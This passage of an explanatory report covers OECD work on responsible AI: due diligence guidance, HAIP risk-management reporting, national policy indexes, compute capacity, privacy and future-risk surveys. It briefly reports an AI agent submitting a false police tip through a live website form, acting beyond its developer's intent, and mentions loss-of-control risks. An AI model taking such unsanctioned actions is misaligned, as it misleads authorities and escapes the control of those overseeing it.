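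The new guidance is voluntary, but the OECD expects National Contact Points to use it. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run these offices, which take complaints about companies and offer mediation but cannot impose fines. Australia's office (AusNCP) announced in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance would follow in mid-2026. The expert group's original plan included such a tool.

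### Tools for doing the work

Companies also need tools to carry out the steps. In 2021, another ONE AI group, on implementing trustworthy AI, produced a framework for comparing such tools. It sorts them into technical tools, such as software that tests a model for bias; procedural tools, such as an audit checklist; and educational tools, such as a course for recruiters. Business at OECD's *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* was industry's contribution to the group's work, which aimed to produce a framework and a database. The OECD now runs a public database of these tools, the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI.

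Companies should still check the tools they find in the Catalogue. In its due diligence guidance, the OECD tells companies to make sure that the tools they use to measure risk have been tested and have "proven, quantifiable utility".

The hiring example shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 500 of the men and 600 of the women are qualified. If the tool shortlists only qualified people, at the rates given earlier, it picks 300 men (60% of those qualified) and 324 women (54%). Among all applicants, the shortlisting rate is 30% for men and 32.4% for women, so women appear to do slightly better. Among qualified applicants, women do worse by six percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but a company that chose the first metric would miss the problem.

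### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies can do all of this work privately, but the HAIP reporting framework asks organisations to describe it in public. HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies started at its summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of that year, the G7 had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including testing for risks, publishing reports on systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

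In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor how organisations applied the code. They then asked the OECD to design a way to do this (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*, UK government copy, 2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

Companies were directly involved in designing the HAIP reporting framework. Business at OECD (2025) says that "leading AI developers" informed the work, and *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an outside review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), mentions a task force of 17 organisations. The review's history of the framework mentions no role for a ONE AI expert group. By this account, the G7, OECD staff and AI companies contributed more to HAIP than the network did.

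The questions fall under seven themes: identifying risks; managing risks and information security; transparency about systems; governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and wider human interests. The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. In late May 2026, the OECD launched a second version, HAIP 2.0, with a simpler form and new questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), the new version also links organisations to the Catalogue.

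### Who reported and what they said

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026. Reports came faster in the second round, but the OECD had also made the form easier and invited more kinds of organisation to use it, so the higher number does not show that more developers of advanced models took part.

According to the OECD (2025), the first round included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and the Japanese telecoms company NTT. Bogen and colleagues also list Amazon and Hitachi. They counted 24 reports by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce account for six of the seven American reports, so at most one of Meta and xAI could have been among the 24. None came from France, the home of Mistral AI. Chinese developers such as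 DeepSeek could not take part because the framework accepts only organisations based in OECD or GPAI members or in places that adhere to the OECD AI Principles.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) is a broadly positive analysis of the first 20 reports. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of testing their systems, including attempts to make them misbehave.

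The second round produced more comparable figures. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found in December 2026 that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 (77%) reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 explained how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's life. Only eight (31%) described assessing the whole system, meaning the model and its tools, data, memory, connections to other systems and working environment.

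The low figure for whole-system assessments matters because much of an agent's potential for harm comes from what it can access. The false police tip described earlier reached detectives' website only because the model could submit a form on a live site. Testing only the model's answers could easily miss that danger. Resources do not fully explain the gap between organisations, since one of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees. It checks what each AI tool "could do without human action".

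### What voluntary reports can show

These percentages describe organisations that chose to take part. Organisations with well-developed safety work have more to gain from publicity, so the 77% figure probably overstates how common such practices are elsewhere. It could also understate how common they are among the 26 organisations, since an organisation may do something without mentioning it. Fewer than half of the 17 task-force organisations that helped design the framework had submitted a report by the time of the review by Bogen and colleagues.

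The review also found the first reports hard to compare and even harder to check. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered a whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and few gave error rates or test scores. Developers of the largest models often cited documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues attribute some of this to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

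The review's survey drew 110 responses through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents are not a representative sample of the AI industry. Brookings, which published the review with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which submitted reports. One author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the review appeared. These ties might have softened the review's criticism, but they give little reason to doubt the criticism it does make.

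The OECD and the participants defend the reports on other grounds. An OECD blog post says the reports let companies learn from one another and give outsiders "unprecedented insight into the inner workings of the AI industry". The claim about unprecedented insight goes too far if the biggest developers mostly link to material that was already public.

The case for internal benefits is stronger, and a company can gain them even if nobody outside reads its report. Participants told the OECD that writing a report helped them build skills and coordinate their staff, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Bogen and colleagues agree that the exercise can reveal gaps and clarify responsibilities.

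Paula Goldman of Salesforce adds a commercial argument in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (July 2026). Countries define risk and transparency differently, and she thinks a shared format can reduce the resulting confusion. Salesforce helped develop the second version of the framework, so it has an interest in the framework's success. A shared format would save companies much more work if regulators accepted a HAIP report in place of their own paperwork.

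The two sides disagree most over comparing the reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues recount that the idea met with objections. A ranking would benefit companies with good practices but might lead those with weak ones to stop reporting. The tick-boxes in HAIP 2.0 are a compromise, since they let readers compare answers without an official score.

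A ticked box is only the organisation's own claim. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report say whether independent auditors have checked any part of it, who they were and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large customers consider the reports when awarding contracts, which would give companies that do not yet take part a reason to do so. It would also give every company a stronger reason to overstate how well it manages risks, so the audits would need to come first.

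## Planning national policy on computing capacity, data protection and future risks

Several of ONE AI's expert groups have also written reports to help governments put the OECD AI Principles into practice. These cover whether national AI policies work, how much computing power a country needs, how AI rules fit with privacy law, and which future risks deserve attention now.

### Reviewing national policy

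The network's national-policies group, which later became the Working Party, produced the first review, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021). It draws on 24 case studies from the group's online meetings and on a database of policies from more than 60 countries. The review examines how governments design, carry out and evaluate AI policy, and identifies practices that others could copy.

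More governments had launched AI policies than had evaluated them. Most countries had guidelines for trustworthy AI, and many funded research institutes or opened public data to developers. Only a few, including Canada, Germany, Singapore, the UK and the US, had published annual reports or begun other work to evaluate their strategies. Measures to address AI's wider effects on the labour market were at a very early stage.

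The review's spending figures are not comparable, even as annual averages, because they cover different levels of government and kinds of spending. The US spent at least $1 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The EU committed €1.5 billion over two years, not counting member states' own spending. Canada's federal and provincial governments together committed C$300 million over 2017–22.

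In many of the case studies, officials described their own government's work. For example, a member of the UK's Office for AI presented the UK strategy, and the head of the US National AI Office presented American research policy. Officials know the practical problems best but have little reason to dwell on failures.

An OECD update covered initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023, and the report to ministers followed in 2024. Evaluation is still a weak point, as only 28% of OECD countries systematically assess the effects of using AI in government, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*.

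In February 2026 the OECD added a numerical measure, the OECD.AI Index. Its technical paper, OECD (2026), describes 28 indicators in five components, one for each of the Principles' recommendations to governments. The OECD puts the data on a common scale, estimates missing values, and then weights and combines the results. The expert group behind the index met eight times over two years.

A combined score can hide important differences between countries. With equal weights, a country scoring 90 on research and 30 on skills gets the same average as one scoring 60 on both, though the two need different policies. The components are therefore more useful than the total, and the OECD does not intend the Index as a ranking. It also advises care in comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. A country's score could then rise without any change in its policies, which is a serious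 limitation in a tool for tracking progress.

The OECD.AI Index covers only OECD members, though the OECD plans to add more countries as data become available. More than half of newly adopted national AI strategies came from developing countries new to the field, according to Stanford HAI's separate *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Levy Yeyati (2025), writing before the OECD.AI Index came out, argued that existing AI readiness indexes reward formal strategies and patents and overlook informal economies, which puts Latin America at a disadvantage. The OECD says its Index does not measure readiness, but it could have the same problem as it expands.

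### Planning computing capacity

AI compute is the hardware and software that people use to train and run AI models. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) concluded that no country had enough data on its AI compute, or a targeted plan for it. The blueprint starts from three questions: how much compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. More detailed questions then fall under three headings:

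- **Capacity:** what is available now, who uses it, and how supply and demand will change.
- **Effectiveness:** whether the country has the skills, laws, research and affordable access to use its compute well.
- **Resilience:** who owns the equipment, which country's laws apply, how fragile the supply chain is, and whether the electricity grid can cope.

The answers depend on what a government wants to do. It might want to train a language model that takes 10^24 arithmetic operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The job would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or about 29 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. The blueprint calls this kind of policy "scale-up". A "scale-out" policy spreads access more widely. If 500 university teams each want eight chips for the same month, they need 4,000 chips in total, but the chips can be in 500 different places.

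The blueprint has no such formula for working out need, and the survey behind it cannot supply one. The survey had 118 respondents, some of whom did not finish. Of the 77 who answered a question on access, 52% had trouble getting enough AI compute. Cost was the most common main barrier (44%), followed by expertise (20%) and availability (13%). Only 2% of respondents were in Africa and 5% in Asia, and 64% worked for organisations with more than 250 people. The survey therefore provides little evidence about small firms or poorer countries, which probably have the most trouble getting compute.

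The compute group's co-chairs at the time included a vice-president of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, and a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies could benefit from public spending on compute. However, the blueprint does not simply recommend large purchases, and says that a good laptop or workstation may be enough for students and junior researchers.

### Applying the questions to Germany

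Germany had 529 data centres in 2025, second only to the US with 5,427, according to Euronews (2026). In November 2022, it also had 34 of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers, the third-highest number. Neither figure measures AI compute, because many data centres have no AI chips and the supercomputer ranking tests how fast machines solve linear equations. Counts can also mislead because supercomputers differ in performance. China had more of the ranked supercomputers than the US (162 against 127), but only 11% of the list's total performance, against 44% for the US.

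The OECD has since tried to measure AI compute more directly, by finding out where cloud companies rent out AI chips. *The geography of AI compute* reports a 2023 pilot covering six providers. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, and another four had compute suitable only for running them. The other 21 of the 38 members had no public cloud AI compute. A later count, in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models.

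The current method, described on the OECD's *AI compute* data page, queries seven providers automatically. It sorts chips into four tiers and gives each "availability zone", a cluster of one or more data centres, the tier of its best chip. If a provider had three zones around Frankfurt and only one offered top-tier chips, one of the three would count as top-tier. That zone would count the same whether it had eight such chips or 80,000, because providers do not publish quantities.

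The data also leave out JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich that opened in September 2025, because it is not a commercial cloud service. With about 24,000 NVIDIA chips, it could in principle finish the training job described above in a little over a day. For a project of that size, Germany's main constraint is likely to be access to the machine. Researchers have to apply for time, and a small company with an urgent job may find it easier to rent chips from a cloud provider. To judge effectiveness, the German government would need to know how many applicants are refused time on JUPITER and how many firms cannot afford the commercial price, which the OECD's location data do not include.

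Germany's computing capacity is less resilient than its data-centre count suggests. The JUPITER supercomputer relies on American-designed chips, and an American cloud company in Frankfurt may have to obey American orders as well as German ones. Such dependence is common. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) tracks more than 170 national AI projects. Over three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of the projects that do so involve a US company. Building more data centres at home would not remove the dependence if the chips and operators still came from abroad.

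### Measuring the environmental effects

The compute group also worked with GPAI experts on a 2022 OECD report, *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications*. It separates the direct effects of making, transporting, running and disposing of computing equipment from the indirect effects, good or bad, of what people do with AI.

Suppose an AI system uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity a year to control the heating in a group of offices, and cuts their energy use by 1,000 megawatt-hours. The net saving is 900. If the owners use some of the money saved to keep the offices warmer, and this takes another 300, the net saving falls to 600. A meter can measure the electricity the AI system uses, but the other figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without it.

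The 2022 report called for common measurement standards, data that separate AI from other computing, and more attention to effects beyond operating energy and emissions, such as water use. Little evidence was available at the time. The blueprint cites a Google study that found machine learning used less than 15% of the company's energy in 2019–21, and an unnamed cloud provider's estimate that business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. Both figures predate the boom in generative AI.

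Companies have published more since then, but their figures are hard to compare. In 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The French developer Mistral put the water use of a one-page answer from its Large 2 model at 45 millilitres, over 170 times as much. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each company counted, which common standards would address. Google included water for cooling its data centres, while Mistral's analysis covered more of the life cycle, including the manufacture of hardware.

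The OECD's compute data do not yet include energy use, but the OECD plans to add estimates. Indirect effects remain much harder to measure because each application needs its own comparison.

### Reconciling AI and privacy rules

AI developers often want large amounts of data, while privacy law limits what they may collect and keep. The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance and its working party responsible for data governance and privacy jointly ran the expert group on AI, data and privacy. The two bodies oversee different standards, and their specialists often use the same words differently. Running the group jointly made it harder for either side to decide alone what those words meant.

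The group's 2024 report, *AI, Data Governance and Privacy*, maps the OECD AI Principles onto the OECD Privacy Guidelines, which date from 1980 and had their last major revision in 2013. The table shows four of the overlaps, based on the wording of the two standards.

| Topic | Emphasis in the AI Principles | Emphasis in the Privacy Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Avoiding discriminatory results | Collecting data by lawful and fair means |
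| Transparency | Helping people understand a system and its outputs | Telling people what data an organisation holds and why |
| Security | Keeping the whole system safe and reliable | Protecting data from loss, misuse and unauthorised access |
| Accountability | Everyone involved, according to their role | The organisation that controls the data |

The two can conflict when someone asks for personal data to be corrected or deleted. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block answers containing it only by also blocking other information about the person.

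Under the Privacy Guidelines, people can challenge data about themselves and, if they succeed, have the data erased or corrected. This is easy in a database, where the date occupies one field. A trained model has no such field, because what it learned about the person is spread across many of the numbers that determine its output. A developer has several options, all with drawbacks:

- **Delete the source data.** This helps with the next model but does not change the current one.
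- **Filter the answers.** This is quick, but the information stays in the model, and a differently worded question may still bring it out.
- **Retrain without the data.** This is the most thorough option. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating the training job described earlier would cost about $1.4 million.
- **Train in separate parts.** Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). With 20 equal parts, the developer would retrain only the affected one, for about $70,000, but each part learns from less data and accuracy may fall.
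- **Adjust the trained model.** This is cheaper than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that the information has gone.

Under the AI Principles, developers should keep AI systems and the datasets behind them traceable so that others can investigate what went wrong. But deleting a person's records removes some of the evidence needed for an investigation. A reasonable compromise is to log the deletion and the model versions it affects, without keeping the personal details.

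The OECD's mapping helps officials notice such conflicts but cannot resolve them, since neither standard is binding. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. A developer working in several countries could still get different decisions on the same deletion request.

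### Preparing for future risks

The Expert Group on AI Futures dealt with problems that are harder to define in advance. Its members discussed possible benefits, risks and policies, and rated their importance in a survey. The resulting OECD report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (November 2024), focuses on ten of each. The table shortens their names, and entries in the same row are not related.

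| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific progress | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clearer rules, including on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation, disinformation and fraud | Restrictions on "red line" uses |
| Less inequality and poverty | Races that neglect safety | Disclosure of key information |
| Progress on climate and other urgent problems | Harm from AI that does not follow human values | Risk management for high-risk systems |
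| Better decisions and forecasts | Concentration of power | Less dangerous competition |
| Better production and sharing of information | Incidents in critical systems | Research on safety and trustworthiness |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Education and retraining |
| Better jobs | Governance that cannot keep up | A stronger role for society |
| More influence for citizens and civil society | Systems too opaque for accountability | Limits on excessive concentration of power |
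| More transparent institutions | More inequality and poverty | Targeted action to secure benefits |

Inequality appears among both the benefits and the risks because AI could reduce or worsen it, depending on who gains access to AI and how governments respond. The experts disagreed more fundamentally about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) and about how seriously to take the danger of humans losing control of it. Loss of control is not one of the ten priority risks.

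Rankings can hide disagreement among experts. If five experts rate a risk at 10 out of 10 and five rate it at 2, its average of 6 places it below a risk that everyone rates at 7. A government that read only the averages would miss that half the experts considered the first risk extremely serious. Ratings of importance also do not measure how likely an event is, and a different group of experts might produce a different list. The list is most useful for deciding what to investigate, and governments would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on each risk.

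Some of the ten risks have materialised since the report came out. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. During Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The video was an attempt to mislead voters, but she won easily. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a small example of an AI system acting in a way its developer did not intend.

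Media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Like all AIM counts, these figures partly reflect press attention. Concentration of power is easier to document, because so many national projects rely on American companies. Surveillance, opaque systems and inequality were already problems before 2024, so new examples do not show whether the experts predicted anything.

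Governments have not always followed the ten policy priorities. One was clearer liability rules, but in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive.

Later OECD work has paid more attention to AI agents, which had no separate entry in the 2024 lists. In March 2026 Francesca Rossi, one of the futures group's first co-chairs, and four colleagues wrote in an OECD blog post that agents were becoming more autonomous and better able to interact with physical and virtual environments. Few companies reported assessing their whole agent systems, which suggests that risk management has not kept pace.

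Another OECD paper, *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), sets out scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A government can test a plan against each scenario, which avoids the averaging problem. For example, if Germany bought many AI chips, some might go unused if progress stalled, or they could become outdated before the government had recovered their cost if progress accelerated. Renting part of the capacity, or buying it in stages, would limit the loss in either case, though renting would leave Germany more dependent on foreign cloud companies.
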